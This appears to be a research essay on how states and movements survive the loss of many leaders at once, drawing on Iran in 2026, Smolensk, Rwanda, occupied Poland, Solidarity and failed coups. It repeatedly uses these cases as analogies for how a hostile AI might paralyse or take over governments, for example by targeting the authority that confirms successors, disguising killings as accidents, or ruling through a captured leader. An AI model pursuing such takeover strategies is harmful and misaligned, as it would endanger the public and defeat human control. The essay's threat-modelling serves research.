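The doctrine is real and much older than the war. The Soufan Center's *Iran’s ‘Mosaic Defense’ Strategy* (2026) traces it to 2005, when the Guards announced a decentralized system of command. Mohammad Ali Jafari, who led them from 2007 to 2019, divided the force into 31 commands that could work alone if an enemy destroyed the others, according to The National's *Iran’s 'mosaic defence'*. RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses* dates the reorganization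 to about 2009, so the Guards probably took several years to put the idea into practice. Michael Connell, an American specialist on Iran's military, described the 31 commands in 2010, so they were not invented later to explain how Iran survived Khamenei's death.

However, Farzin Nadimi, a defence specialist at the Washington Institute, told RFE/RL that the purpose of the Guards' system is to help provincial units and the Basij resist an invading army. Each command has its own intelligence, weapons and chain of command, so it could go on fighting if it lost contact with Tehran. But nobody invaded Iran in 2026, and the Guards fought back mainly with long-range missiles and drones. Their missile force has its own national commander, outside the provincial system, so the 31 commands do not by themselves explain how Iran kept firing ballistic missiles at Israel.

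Standing instructions would explain more, and Araghchi told Al Jazeera on 1 March that military units were isolated and following general instructions given in advance. The Soufan Center, RFE/RL and The National all quote this claim, so they count as a single source. Araghchi also had reasons to make it. If Washington believed him, it would see little point in killing more leaders. The claim also excused Iran's strikes on Oman, which had mediated between Iran and the United States. Araghchi said isolated units had attacked Oman by mistake.

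Iran's quick retaliation fits what Araghchi said, but it also fits the simpler explanation that enough senior officers survived to give orders in the usual way. Sascha Bruchmann of the International Institute for Strategic Studies thought in early March that the size of Iran's barrages implied a working command system. If he was right, the attackers had killed many commanders without breaking the chain of command, and Iran may not have needed much decentralization.

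Some accounts also say Iran had named successors several ranks deep. Governments keep such lists secret, so outsiders can judge only by how quickly Iran filled its posts. In June 2025, it replaced its top commanders within a day. But Iran may not have had an agreed successor to its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The Jerusalem Post's *Heidari* reports that an Iranian official denied Khamenei had recommended his son.

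Iran had many experienced people to choose from. Ahmad Vahidi, who replaced Pakpour as head of the Guards, had been interior minister and defence minister. Mohsen Rezaei, who has run the security council since August, commanded the Guards in the 1980s. A country can build up such a reserve over forty years, but if the engineers who understand a new AI model were killed, no retired predecessors could replace them.

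### Fighting without coordination

Iran's units may have fought badly together even if they could fight on alone. Colin Clarke of the Soufan Center told RFE/RL that scattered units would be harder to find and destroy but less effective, because they would not reach critical mass. He expected elite units to keep fighting and less experienced ones to become confused. The strikes on 28 February made poor coordination more likely by killing Shirazi and Mousavi, whose jobs were to make different forces work together.

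Some of Iran's early attacks look like the work of units that nobody was controlling. Missiles and drones hit hotels and shopping malls in the Gulf. On 4 March Turkey said it had intercepted an Iranian missile, and the next day Azerbaijan accused Iran of sending drones against an airport. Iran's armed forces chief denied both. These incidents could also have been navigation errors, or deliberate attacks that Iran did not want to admit. They fit the worry that standing orders to attack are harder to cancel than to issue, because a unit that has lost contact with Tehran cannot receive an order to stop. The temporary ceasefires later in the war suggest that Tehran kept or recovered enough control to restrain most of its forces.

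Iran's foreign allies coordinated less than they had during the Gaza war, when armed groups from across the region met in Lebanon to agree on targets and timing. In March 2026 a source close to Hezbollah told The National that the groups now had no central command room, only a shared understanding of the risks. By then Hezbollah was in a full-scale war with Israel, Iraqi groups had claimed some attacks, and the Houthis in Yemen had stayed out. The Houthis may have had their own reasons to wait, and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah before the war. Even so, the groups had no shared plan for fighting their common enemy and acted at different times.

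This matters less for a war of attrition than it would for a shutdown of data centres. One Iranian province can do some damage by firing its own missiles, but in the example of the 100 operators, 40 people who act alone achieve nothing.

### A leader nobody has seen

The strike that killed Ali Khamenei also injured Mojtaba, who has not appeared in public since. By early June he had issued about a dozen written statements, and Pezeshkian and a senior general said they had met him, according to Space War's *Is Iran's new supreme leader taking up the reins of power?* In July he missed his father's weeklong funeral, and Hafezi and McDowall note that he did not even send a written message to the main ceremonies.

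Iranian officials blamed his absence on threats to his security, while Western intelligence and media reports described severe burns and leg wounds, according to The Week's *Security threats or severe injuries?* (2026). In October his representative in the Guards said he was completely fit and staying out of sight because of the war. *Tehran Games* (Azizi, 2026) reported in December that he still avoided audio and video and communicated through letters and deputies.

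Outsiders can't easily tell a healthy leader in a secure bunker from an incapacitated one whose aides write his letters. Yet Iran has continued to make appointments in Mojtaba Khamenei's name. *Mojtaba Khamenei’s latest power move* (Pavithran, 2026) reports that he changed much of the top military command in August. He also chose Rezaei to run the security council that month, and by November Rezaei was setting out Iran's terms for peace on American television.

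People can coordinate around an order even if some doubt who wrote it, as long as each expects the others to obey. Senior Iranians have a strong motive to treat the letters as genuine, because a public dispute could split the regime and endanger them all. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz saw the same self-interest when dictators died of natural causes.

The arrangement would be much less stable if two factions produced conflicting letters. When rumours spread that Zelensky had fled, he ended them by filming himself in the street, but Mojtaba Khamenei may be unable to appear or think it too dangerous. If so, his attackers have some of the benefits of decapitation without having killed him. In August, *Iran's disfigured supreme leader remains invisible six months into an existential war* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026) described his absence as a vacuum at the heart of the country's leadership and found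 that questions about his role were becoming more fraught as Iran faced critical decisions about the war.

It is unclear how many of those decisions he makes. Farzan Sabet, an Iran expert at the Geneva Graduate Institute, thought in June that the leader probably oversaw the general direction of policy with help from his office. If Sabet is right, Iran's daily decisions no longer depend heavily on its leader, which would make killing him less useful to an attacker than killing his father was.

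### Who gained power

In June 2026 a group of soldiers, clerics and civilians was running Iran, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026). By December, outsiders disagreed about who led the group. On 5 December the director of the CIA, John Ratcliffe, said that the Guards were "calling the shots" and could remove Mojtaba Khamenei if they disliked his actions. Rudaw's *CIA chief says IRGC calls the shots in Iran* (2026) points out that the constitution gives the Guards no such power. Azizi instead sees Khamenei consolidating his own position by promoting hardliners close to him. Ratcliffe's remark deserves some caution, because the head of an enemy intelligence service might hope to set the Guards and the supreme leader against each other.

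On either account, men with a background in the Guards now have great influence, and they have taken a hard line. Rezaei has set seven conditions for reopening the strait, including an end to the American blockade of Iranian ports. He has also threatened American bases in Europe and data centres in the Gulf if full-scale fighting resumes. DePetris predicted roughly this when he warned that killing Iran's leaders would produce a more dangerous regime. But Ali Khamenei might also have taken a harder line after months of bombing had he lived, so the change of leaders may not be the cause.

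Another explanation for Iran's survival is that no force inside the country was ready to take over. Trump urged Iranians to seize their government and promised immunity to soldiers who surrendered. Israel bombed the headquarters of the Basij, which has often suppressed protests. Neither the appeals nor the bombing produced a rival government or a large mutiny. This explanation fits Hosmer's account of why invasions worked, but one like it is easy to propose after any failed attack, because some condition for success is always missing.

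The lack of such a force also explains only why Iran's government did not fall. A hostile AI might need just a few days of paralysis, but Iran's attackers do not seem to have achieved even that. The armed forces were firing within hours, and no later report describes a period in which the state could not act.

Iranian units knew who their enemy was, though, and had spent twenty years preparing for this war. A government facing an AI for the first time might have to work out what was attacking it and how to respond.

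### The June agreement

The best evidence that decapitation produced results is the agreement to halt the war that the United States and Iran announced on 15 June. Trump had already claimed in March that the campaign had achieved regime change. In June he said that the war had removed a first and a second set of leaders, and that the third set was smart, "very rational" and "not radicalized". On this view, Israel and the United States kept removing leaders until they reached some who would make a deal.

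Ali Khamenei had refused to compromise with the United States for decades, but the men who replaced him signed a memorandum within four months of his death. They had seen their predecessors killed, and fear may have made them more willing to stop.

But Iran was already in talks with the United States when the attack began, so it did not need a new leader to start negotiating. By June it had also suffered months of bombing and heavy economic damage, and the United States wanted oil moving through the strait again for its own reasons. Any of these could have produced a deal with the old leadership. The killings may even have made a deal harder to reach. Larijani had been a nuclear negotiator and had helped the 2015 nuclear agreement through parliament, so he might have persuaded other conservatives to accept a new one.

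The agreement has not held well either. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) describes stalled talks and continuing strikes by both sides, though the fighting is less intense than at the start. Iran has not agreed to give up its nuclear programme for good, and doing so would have been much stronger evidence of capitulation.

### Proposals to target leaders again

In late November, American officials were debating whether to resume attacks on Iran's senior leaders to remove hardliners, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration debates strikes on senior Iranian leaders*, which cites NBC News. Supporters argued that the strikes would pressure the remaining leaders and help end the war. Opponents thought they would harden Iran's position and make American promises less credible in later negotiations. Some military leaders also feared for the safety of American officials,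 a reasonable worry given that Iran had tried to kill Trump and his aides after Soleimani's death.

The proposal is hard to reconcile with Trump's praise for the third set of leaders. If the earlier killings had left rational people in charge, there would be few hardliners to remove five months later. Supporters could reply that the wrong people have risen since June, and Rezaei's promotion in August is some evidence of this. But then the attackers would have to keep judging and removing successors as long as Iran could replace them, with little control over who came next.

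Trump had not decided by the time of the report, and had suggested he might wait until the new year before taking major action. The United States was relying mainly on the naval blockade instead. By 4 December it had turned back or redirected at least 163 vessels, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*, and Ratcliffe expected the blockade to end Iran's oil export income by the end of the month. Trump also said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes once it had a new government. Rezaei replied that day that Iran's seven conditions were not negotiable.

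## Governments and societies that lost many leaders at once

Iran had eight months between its two wars to promote people and prepare for another attack. Other governments have lost many leaders at once and without warning, to a bomb or a plane crash. Accidents are the mildest of these cases because nobody is waiting to exploit the loss of leaders.

### Smolensk, 2010

On 10 April 2010, a Polish air force plane crashed in fog near Smolensk, Russia, killing President Lech Kaczyński and the other 95 people on board. The dead included the head of the central bank, the chief of the general staff and the commanders of the army, navy and air force, according to RFE/RL's *Poland Strives To Normalize National Life After Death Of President, Elite* (2010).

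The speaker of Poland's parliament, Bronisław Komorowski, became acting president within hours. By the next day the armed forces had acting chiefs and the central bank had an interim director. Sancho, Fuerte and Effron (2016) report in *How Poland Is Recovering From a Real-Life 'Designated Survivor' Situation* that nobody objected to Komorowski, even though he came from a rival party.

The first hours were less orderly. Radosław Sikorski, the foreign minister, phoned to warn Prime Minister Donald Tusk but reached Tusk's wife instead. A Polish journalist near the crash remembered panic in Warsaw over who was now president. The constitution settled that question, and Tusk called an emergency cabinet meeting. The confusion did no lasting harm, but Poland had no other urgent decision to make that morning.

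The crash also spared most of the people who ran the country. Poland's prime minister and cabinet hold more executive power than its president, and the policy analyst Piotr Maciej Kaczyński (2010) points out that no sitting minister was on the plane. The cabinet lost three deputy ministers. The armed forces were hit harder, losing almost their entire high command. The commanders' deputies took over, but they did not have to defend Poland against an attack.

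Before the Smolensk crash, Poland already barred the president, the prime minister and the speakers of the two houses from sharing a plane, but the rule did not cover military commanders, according to Eile's *Death in Smolensk*. Poland had also had a warning in 2008, when a military plane crash killed 20 people returning from a conference on flight safety, most of them senior air force personnel, according to Arab News.

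The crash did more lasting damage to public trust. Investigators blamed bad weather and crew errors, but an aviation consultant told Sancho and colleagues in 2016 that a third of Poles still believed it was an assassination or a terrorist attack. The late president's party had won an election in 2015 after promising to reopen the case. If an AI killed a cabinet in what looked like an accident, people who disagreed about the cause would struggle to agree on whom to resist.

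### Bombings and another crash

Governments under more pressure than Poland have also filled their vacancies quickly.

| Place and date | Who died | Who took over | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rangoon, July 1947 | Aung San and six other members of Burma's interim cabinet | U Nu | One day |
| Tehran, June 1981 | Iran's chief justice and more than 70 others | A new chief justice | Days |
| Tehran, August 1981 | Iran's president and prime minister | An acting prime minister, then an elected president | Three days, then about a month |
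| Rangoon, October 1983 | Four South Korean ministers and several senior officials | New ministers | Within a week |
| Bahawalpur, August 1988 | Pakistan's president, who also led the army, and several generals | The chairman of the Senate and the deputy army chief | Hours |

Iran faced the hardest conditions, because in June 1981 it was at war with Iraq and with an armed opposition at home, and it had just removed its president. On 28 June a bomb killed 27 members of parliament and Mohammad Beheshti, the most powerful man in the country after Ruhollah Khomeini. According to Iranian accounts, wounded members attended parliament's next session on stretchers to make up a quorum. In July voters elected a new president, Mohammad-Ali Rajai, and five weeks later a second bomb killed him and his prime minister. In October voters elected Ali Khamenei, who had barely survived a bomb on 27 June.

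None of this stopped Iran's war effort. In late September Iranian forces broke the Iraqi siege of Abadan. A plane crash then killed the defence minister and the acting chief of staff, and the following May Iran recaptured Khorramshahr. Khomeini was alive throughout, so every new official could claim his approval. The bombings are therefore an example of a state losing the officials directly below its leader, as Iran did again in June 2025.

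South Korea's president, Chun Doo-hwan, also survived when North Korean agents tried to kill him during a visit to Burma in 1983, because their bomb went off before he arrived. The dead included Kim Jae-ik, the adviser behind Chun's campaign against inflation. Inflation stayed low without Kim, perhaps because the government had already made the hardest decisions. Chun chose not to retaliate militarily, and the American troops stationed in South Korea gave the North a strong reason not to follow up the attack.

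In Pakistan, by contrast, the top leader died. Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq was both president and army chief, and less than three months earlier he had dismissed his prime minister and dissolved the National Assembly, leaving very few people who could lawfully take charge. But the Senate chairman, Ghulam Ishaq Khan, was still in office and became acting president that evening. Mirza Aslam Beg, who had left on a different plane, took over the army. He could probably have seized power, but he let an election go ahead. The party of Benazir Bhutto, whose father Zia's regime had hanged, won it. Pakistan was never paralyzed, but Zia's death opened the way for his opponents to govern.

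Burma shows why the effect of losing a leader can't be judged only by how fast the post is filled. Aung San had led the country close to independence when a rival politician, U Saw, had him murdered. U Saw seems to have expected the British governor to appoint him, but the governor chose Aung San's colleague U Nu the next day. Burma became independent in January 1948 as planned, and U Saw was hanged. But communists rebelled that March and the Karen minority the following January, and for a time the government controlled little beyond the capital. Aung San had commanded the army and won the trust of several minorities, so he might have held more of the country together. He might also have failed, because he had already broken with the communists, and many Karens wanted their own state.

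In each of these cases, a surviving authority chose the successors or made people accept them: the governor in Burma, Khomeini in Iran, Chun in South Korea, and the constitution, backed by the army, in Pakistan. An AI trying to paralyze a government would have reason to target that authority too.

### The Houthi cabinet

On 28 August 2025 an Israeli strike on a meeting in Sanaa killed Ahmed al-Rahawi, the prime minister of the Houthi government in Yemen, along with nine ministers and two cabinet officials. The Houthis named an acting prime minister two days later. The day after that, they fired a missile at an Israeli tanker in the Red Sea, according to AFP's *Yemen's Huthis hold funeral for PM killed in Israeli strike* (2025).

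The strike removed about half the cabinet, but AFP describes the cabinet's role as mainly administrative. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Rahawi was outside the inner circle of the Houthi leader, Abdul-Malik al-Houthi. An analyst at the Sana'a Center, a Yemeni research institute, went further and called the whole government a front for officers unknown to the public. On this view, the strike was not a decapitation like Israel's attacks on Hezbollah and Iran, and formal rank was a poor guide to whose loss would disrupt the movement.

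The August strike may also have killed a real commander. In October the Houthis announced the death of their military chief of staff, Muhammad al-Ghamari, and Israel said he had died in that strike. If so, they hid his death for seven weeks and kept launching attacks. They had been much quicker to admit the death of Saleh al-Samad, their head of state, in 2018. Ynetnews' *Deny, acknowledge, replace, repeat* suggests that an empty presidency would have undermined their claim to be a sovereign government. A movement can secretly replace only those leaders whom few people ever see.

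The strike may still have worked, since an organization investigating its own members has less time to fight its enemies. *Inside the Houthi crackdown after Israel's strike*, an opinion piece in Daily Sabah, argues that the strike strained the movement's cohesion and set it hunting for spies. The Houthis detained at least 11 United Nations workers within days, and a Yemeni source told AFP of dozens of other arrests. Middle East Eye found more confusion and grief in Houthi areas than after any earlier strike.

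Any such damage was temporary. According to *Houthis won't seize Aden, Yemeni government forces say* (Stewart and Azhari, 2026), the Houthis went on the offensive in July 2026 and by late November were within 60 kilometres of Aden, the base of Yemen's internationally recognized government.

### Rwanda, 1994

On the evening of 6 April 1994, attackers whose identity is still disputed shot down a plane carrying Rwanda's president, Juvénal Habyarimana, and the head of its army. The prime minister, Agathe Uwilingiyimana, was a moderate, and the commander of the UN peacekeepers wanted her to speak to the country on the radio. The next morning, soldiers killed her and ten Belgian peacekeepers sent to protect her. They also killed the president of the constitutional court and several opposition ministers.

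These second killings mattered at least as much as the first, because they removed the people with the best claim to fill the vacancy left by the plane crash. Within three days Hutu extremists had formed their own government. Over about a hundred days, soldiers, militias and local officials murdered at least half a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority.

Rwanda lost its president, prime minister and army chief in less than a day, but the state was not paralyzed. Officials carried out orders from the capital with horrifying efficiency. The extremists already had the presidential guard, the militias and a radio station when the leaders died, and the moderates had nothing comparable.

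The southern prefecture of Butare shows that individual leaders could still make a difference. Its prefect, Jean-Baptiste Habyalimana, opposed the killing, and Butare was spared most of it for nearly two weeks. The new government then dismissed him, the interim president gave a speech there urging people to get to "work", and large-scale massacres began. Resistance that had relied on a lawful official lost much of its protection once he was gone, though his dismissal was not the only cause of the massacres, since the government also brought in soldiers and militiamen.

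A hostile AI could prepare a faction in advance to take power after a government lost many of its leaders. But the best-organized surviving group might be an army that wanted to destroy the AI.

### Destroying a leading class

Some attackers have tried to remove everyone who might lead a resistance before it could form. Germany and the Soviet Union both did this in Poland after invading it in September 1939. By the spring of 1940 the Germans had killed roughly 50,000 people, including teachers, priests, landowners and officials, and another campaign that year killed about 3,500 political and intellectual leaders. In April and May 1940 the Soviet secret police shot nearly 22,000 Polish prisoners in the Katyn massacre. Many were reserve officers who had been doctors, lawyers or teachers in civilian life.

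That is about 75,000 people in total, or 0.2 percent of Poland's pre-war population of 35 million, but a far higher share of the people who usually ran things.

Poles organized a resistance despite losing many of their leaders. On 27 September 1939, the day before Warsaw surrendered, Polish officers founded the organization that became the Home Army, which had more than 300,000 members by the summer of 1944. The Polish Underground State grew around it, with secret courts, schools and a council of political parties. When the Germans captured the Home Army's commander, Stefan Rowecki, in June 1943, his deputy took over.

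The killings did not prevent organized Polish resistance, but they may have delayed or weakened it. The Home Army began its nationwide rising only in 1944, and the Germans crushed its Warsaw revolt that autumn after 63 days. Much of the delay was deliberate, because the Home Army's leaders wanted to wait until Germany was nearly beaten and to spare civilians from reprisals. Still, the Home Army had to train new officers in secret, and it would have been stronger with those who died at Katyn.

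The Soviet zone gives the counter-argument more support. Both occupiers killed the elite, but the Soviets also broke up the networks underneath and faced much less resistance. The underground in their zone stayed small and divided until Germany invaded in 1941. Soviet police infiltrated it and arrested many of its leaders, including the general who had founded the organization in Warsaw, and deported more than 300,000 people to the east. The comparison is imperfect because Poles were a minority in much of the Soviet zone and had less than two years to organize.

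### The internment of Solidarity

Forty years later, Poland's communist government used a less bloody method against Solidarity, an independent trade union that had nearly 10 million members in 1981. On the night of 12 to 13 December that year, the government declared martial law, cut the telephone lines and began interning the union's organizers. Within days it held about 5,000 people, including the union's leader, Lech Wałęsa.

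The five thousand people arrested were only 0.05 percent of the membership, but their removal helped prevent a national strike. Workers struck at many factories, shipyards and mines, but each group was largely on its own, so troops and riot police could deal with them one at a time. Police shot nine miners dead at the Wujek coal mine. The last major strike, at another mine, ended on 28 December. The effect of the arrests can't be separated from that of the tanks and the disconnected telephones, but the outcome was close to what the example of the 100 operators predicts when people cannot tell who else will act.

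Some organizers had escaped. In April 1982 they set up a secret national committee, and one of its members, Zbigniew Bujak, stayed free until May 1986. Underground newspapers kept supporters in touch. In 1989 the government legalized Solidarity again, and that June the union's candidates won almost every seat they could contest.

The Polish government's repression of Solidarity seemed to be working over eight months, although it had failed after eight years. When Solidarity's secret committee called a general strike for November 1982, few people took part. The repression delayed Solidarity's return by more than seven years, and that return owed a good deal to a failing economy and to a Soviet leader who would not send troops.

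### Measuring the effect on resistance

The best statistical evidence that leaders matter to a mass movement is indirect and concerns leaders whom a government expelled. Many leaders of the failed German revolutions of 1848 and 1849 went to the United States, where they campaigned against slavery. In *Leadership in Social Movements* (2021), the economists Christian Dippel and Stephan Heblich found that towns where these exiles settled had two-thirds higher enlistment in the Union Army during the Civil War. The exiles had about a decade to campaign through local newspapers and clubs. This suggests that a society loses some of its ability to mobilize people when its organizers go, and that newly chosen replacements may need years to build the same following.

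Repression can also produce opponents. In *The Geography of Repression and Opposition to Autocracy* (2023), María Angélica Bautista and colleagues studied Chile under Augusto Pinochet, whose government killed more people in counties near military bases. In the 1988 referendum on his rule, those counties voted against him at higher rates. But the referendum came fifteen years after he took power, and an AI that had won by then would not allow such a vote.

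*The Phoenix Effect of State Repression* (2015), by the political scientist Evgeny Finkel, compares Jewish resistance in three ghettos under German occupation. Armed groups lasted longer where political persecution under an earlier government had taught some members to work underground. Three ghettos are a small sample, but the finding supports Stewart's suspicion that practice makes organizations resilient. Most people in rich democracies lack that practice because they have never had to organize in secret.

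### Help from outside

Almost every state or movement that recovered had outside support. Poland in 2010 was at peace and in NATO. Solidarity had the Catholic Church, and money and printing equipment from the West. The Home Army answered to a Polish government in exile, first in France and then in London, which could confirm new commanders, and Britain helped parachute in 316 trained soldiers. Rwanda's moderates, by contrast, had a UN force of about 2,500, but the Security Council voted to cut it to 270 two weeks into the genocide.

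The Polish underground also lost its outside support. In March 1945 the Soviet Union seized 16 of its leaders, including the last commander of the Home Army and the chief delegate of the government in exile. The underground had replaced lost leaders before, but now the Red Army held the country, and in early July Britain and the United States stopped recognizing the government in London. The Underground State dissolved itself by the end of the month. If a hostile AI attacked many governments at once, the survivors in each country might have no foreign government to turn to.

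## Seizing the leader: coups and conquests

When a ruler is killed, someone else can take over. Capturing the ruler may be more useful, because the captor can try to give orders through the captive. Soldiers have seized enough rulers in coups to show when this works.

### Making a coup look certain

The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that a coup is a coordination game like the one facing Schelling's mob, rather than a battle that the stronger side wins or a kind of election that the more popular side wins. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains that few officers want a civil war, and those who back the losers may go to prison or die, so officers try to work out who is going to win and join that side. Singh interviewed officers who had lived through coups in Ghana, and Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of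 Military Coups*, reports that most said their own politics had little to do with their choice.

Suppose an officer has to choose between the president and coup plotters, and slightly prefers the president. The officer gains 10 points by backing the president if the president wins, gains 8 by backing the plotters if they win, and loses 20 points by backing the losing side. If p is the president's chance of winning, loyalty is worth 10p − 20(1 − p) and joining the coup is worth 8(1 − p) − 20p. The officer should join the plotters once p falls below about 48 percent, despite preferring the president.

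Plotters therefore need to convince everyone that they have already won, which Singh calls "making a fact" (Sutton 2016, reviewing *Seizing Power*). They usually take over the main television or radio station and announce that the whole army supports the coup. If officers believe the announcement, it comes true. Holding the ruler makes the announcement more believable and stops the ruler from denying it, but in Singh's theory this is only one way to change what officers expect.

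Edward Luttwak, who wrote a well-known handbook on coups, gives much more weight to seizing the head of government. *Why Turkey's Coup d'État Failed* (Luttwak, 2016) makes it the first rule of a successful coup.

### How often coups succeed

About half of all coup attempts succeed. The updated version of Powell and Thyne's (2011) widely used list has 475 attempts between 1950 and 2017, of which 235 succeeded. Singh's list has 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000, of which 238 succeeded.

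Coup plotters who already hold senior positions succeed more often. In *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021) found that officers who belonged to the political elite, such as defence ministers and chiefs of staff, succeeded in 76.4 percent of their attempts, compared with 29 percent for other officers. Singh, who sorted plotters by rank, also found that senior officers did better. He thinks people believe a general who says the army is united, but would doubt a captain who said the same.

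Sutton points out that senior officers may succeed because they command more force. They may also be better at judging the army's mood, and so avoid attempts that would fail. Either explanation would account for the percentages without Singh's theory.

These figures do not separate coups that captured the ruler from coups that did not, so they cannot settle the disagreement between Singh and Luttwak. A coup also counts as a failure in these figures if the plotters lose power within seven days (Powell and Thyne) or ten days (Albrecht and colleagues), so, like the studies of armed groups, they would not show paralysis that lasted only a few days.

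### Captive governments

In four of the five coups below, the plotters held the head of government and still lost.

| Coup | Whom the plotters held | Who opposed them in the state's name | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, February 1981 | The cabinet and about 350 members of parliament | The king and a group of junior ministers | Failed in about 18 hours |
| Soviet Union, August 1991 | President Mikhail Gorbachev | Boris Yeltsin, president of the Russian republic | Failed in three days |
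| Venezuela, April 2002 | President Hugo Chávez | The attorney general and loyal officers | Failed in two days |
| Burkina Faso, September 2015 | The interim president and prime minister | The speaker of the interim parliament | Failed in a week |
| Niger, July 2023 | President Mohamed Bazoum | The foreign minister, and Bazoum himself | Succeeded |

Spain lost access to nearly all its elected leaders at once when Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero and about 200 civil guards stormed parliament during a vote on a new prime minister. The whole cabinet was in the room. That evening the junior ministers, who had not been there, formed an interim authority under Francisco Laína, the director of state security. A general in Valencia had sent tanks into the streets, and other regional commanders were waiting to see what would happen.

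King Juan Carlos spent the evening telephoning those commanders. Shortly after one in the morning he appeared on television in uniform and said he had ordered the military to defend the constitutional order. In On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook*, Singh says this broadcast defeated the coup. The calls probably helped too, because many commanders knew the king's position before he went on air. His word mattered so much partly because the plotters had claimed to be acting in his name. They had captured the government but not the king, so he could expose the claim as false.

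Japanese rebels made a similar mistake in February 1936. Junior officers killed several leading politicians and generals and occupied central Tokyo, hoping to give the emperor better advisers. Orbach thinks undecided officers had begun to expect them to win. Then Emperor Hirohito ordered the army to put the revolt down and threatened to lead the Imperial Guard against it himself. Even the rebels regarded his authority as divine, and they gave up within days.

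Orbach uses this case to argue that Singh underrates belief. If the undecided officer in the example saw serving under the plotters as being as bad as losing, at −20 points, that officer would never join them, however likely they were to win. Orbach makes the same point about Germany in July 1944, when many officers would not turn against Hitler while he was alive. Plotters can't win over such officers just by looking strong, so they need the person those officers would obey.

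The Soviet plotters should have won easily. They included the vice president, the defence minister and the head of the KGB, and The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* notes that all the senior officers supported them. They held Gorbachev at his holiday house in Crimea, cut his telephone lines and announced that he was ill. But they failed to arrest Yeltsin, whom Russians had elected two months earlier. According to Orbach's summary of Singh, Yeltsin's side had much less force but persuaded people, partly with false information, that the plotters were feeble old men whose troops were deserting. The plotters came to doubt that their soldiers would obey, and cancelled an attack on the Russian parliament.

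Gorbachev returned to Moscow after three days, but most of his power had gone to Yeltsin and the leaders of the other republics. The Soviet Union dissolved that December. Gorbachev had been losing power to the republics for more than a year, so the coup was not the only cause. Still, when a leader is isolated for even a few days, people may start taking orders from someone else and continue to do so after the leader returns.

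The Venezuelan plotters tried to use their captive's authority by saying that Chávez had resigned, which would have made his removal look lawful. The attorney general, Isaías Rodríguez, got onto live television by letting broadcasters think he was about to resign, then said that Chávez had not resigned. The same day, the plotters' new president, the businessman Pedro Carmona, dissolved the National Assembly and the Supreme Court, which alienated officers who had been willing to accept a resignation. The presidential guard retook the palace, a paratroop commander refused to recognize Carmona, and Chávez was back in office early on 14 April.

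### Burkina Faso and Niger

The coups in Burkina Faso and Niger began in almost the same way, when the presidential guard turned on the president, but they ended differently.

In Burkina Faso the presidential guard burst into a cabinet meeting and seized the interim president, Michel Kafando, and his prime minister. The speaker of the interim parliament, Chérif Sy, declared himself acting head of state and used a secret radio station to call for resistance. Crowds protested, and after several days regular army units marched on the capital from the provinces. The guard had only about 1,200 men and soon gave way. Singh's theory explains why the army needed to see that resistance was likely to succeed, but comparing the size of the two forces would also have predicted the result.

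Niger's presidential guard seized Bazoum on 26 July 2023. His office said the army was ready to attack the guard if it did not back down. That evening, officers from several branches of the security forces announced together on television that he had lost power. The next day the army's command endorsed the coup, saying it wanted to avoid bloodshed. This sequence is very close to what Singh would predict.

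Bazoum's foreign minister, Hassoumi Massoudou, declared himself acting head of government and urged citizens to resist. Bazoum refused to resign and kept making public statements from captivity. Neither of them had troops, and after the army's announcement no officer could expect others to fight for them. West African governments threatened to restore Bazoum by force but never did. The state kept working under the generals, which suggests that a free official with a good legal claim is useful only while soldiers still think others might obey.

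### Turkey, where the president escaped

On the night of 15 July 2016, coup plotters in Turkey seized the chief of the general staff, Hulusi Akar, but failed to capture the country's political leader. The Nation's *Why Turkey’s Coup Failed* reports that they tried to persuade Akar to join and then to force him. He refused, so holding him gave them little of his authority. According to Carnegie Endowment (2016), one reason the plotters could not gather enough force was that they were acting outside the chain of command.

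The coup plotters seized the state broadcaster and had a newsreader read a statement that named no leader. Singh thought this was a mistake because an anonymous statement puts nobody at risk, whereas a general who shows his face must believe he can win.

President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan was on holiday at a coastal resort. Just after midnight he appeared on the news channel CNN Türk by video call and asked people to go into the streets. The plotters raided his hotel in the early hours, after he had left. They also raided the channel, but only after his appeal had aired.

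Much of the resistance did not wait for Erdoğan, so this case fits Luttwak's rule less well than it seems to. *Turkey* (Esen and Gumuscu, 2017) reports that the prime minister had already gone on television at about 11 p.m. to call the operation an insurrection. In Mamak, a district of Ankara, the governing party contacted 105,000 members within half an hour of the first news, and a crowd of thousands kept the tanks at the local base from leaving. People elsewhere were already gathering at party offices when Erdoğan spoke. In Istanbul, local authorities blocked roads and other important sites with about 6,000 trucks and earthmovers.

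If the plotters had caught Erdoğan at 10 p.m., the prime minister, the party and most of the generals would still have opposed them. But it was only after his appeal that the country's religious authority told imams in more than 86,000 mosques to call people into the streets. Seeing him held prisoner might also have persuaded hesitant officers that the coup was winning. His escape clearly helped defeat the coup, but nobody can tell whether his capture would have changed the result.

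The party that organized this resistance had about 10 million members, 1.6 million of them activists. Few governments could call on a comparable organization in an AI crisis.

The coup also raises doubts about the power of a single broadcast. Orbach thinks plotters can no longer create a false certainty in a country with so many television channels and social networks. Singh was more cautious, telling On the Media that Twitter spreads information well but privately, so nobody can be sure who else has seen it.

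Benin's failed coup fits Orbach's view. On 7 December 2025, soldiers announced on state television that they had removed President Patrice Talon. But they had not captured him, and he appeared on television that evening. Most of the army stayed loyal, and Nigeria sent aircraft to help him.

### Captured emperors

The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru are the best-known cases of a few outsiders ruling a state through its captive leader. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses them to argue that a fairly weak AI might be able to take over the world. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about AI forecasting and says he is not a historian, thinks the conquerors had better technology and more cunning than their enemies, but not overwhelmingly so. In his view, an AI might advise one group of humans in a conflict with the rest and end up as their real ruler.

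Hernán Cortés reached the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in November 1519 with a few hundred Spaniards and some local allies. He took the emperor, Moctezuma, hostage in a palace and by his own account ruled through him for about six months. (The historian Matthew Restall, in *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, doubts that Moctezuma was under Spanish control for most of that time. If Restall is right, the captivity achieved much less than Cortés claimed.)

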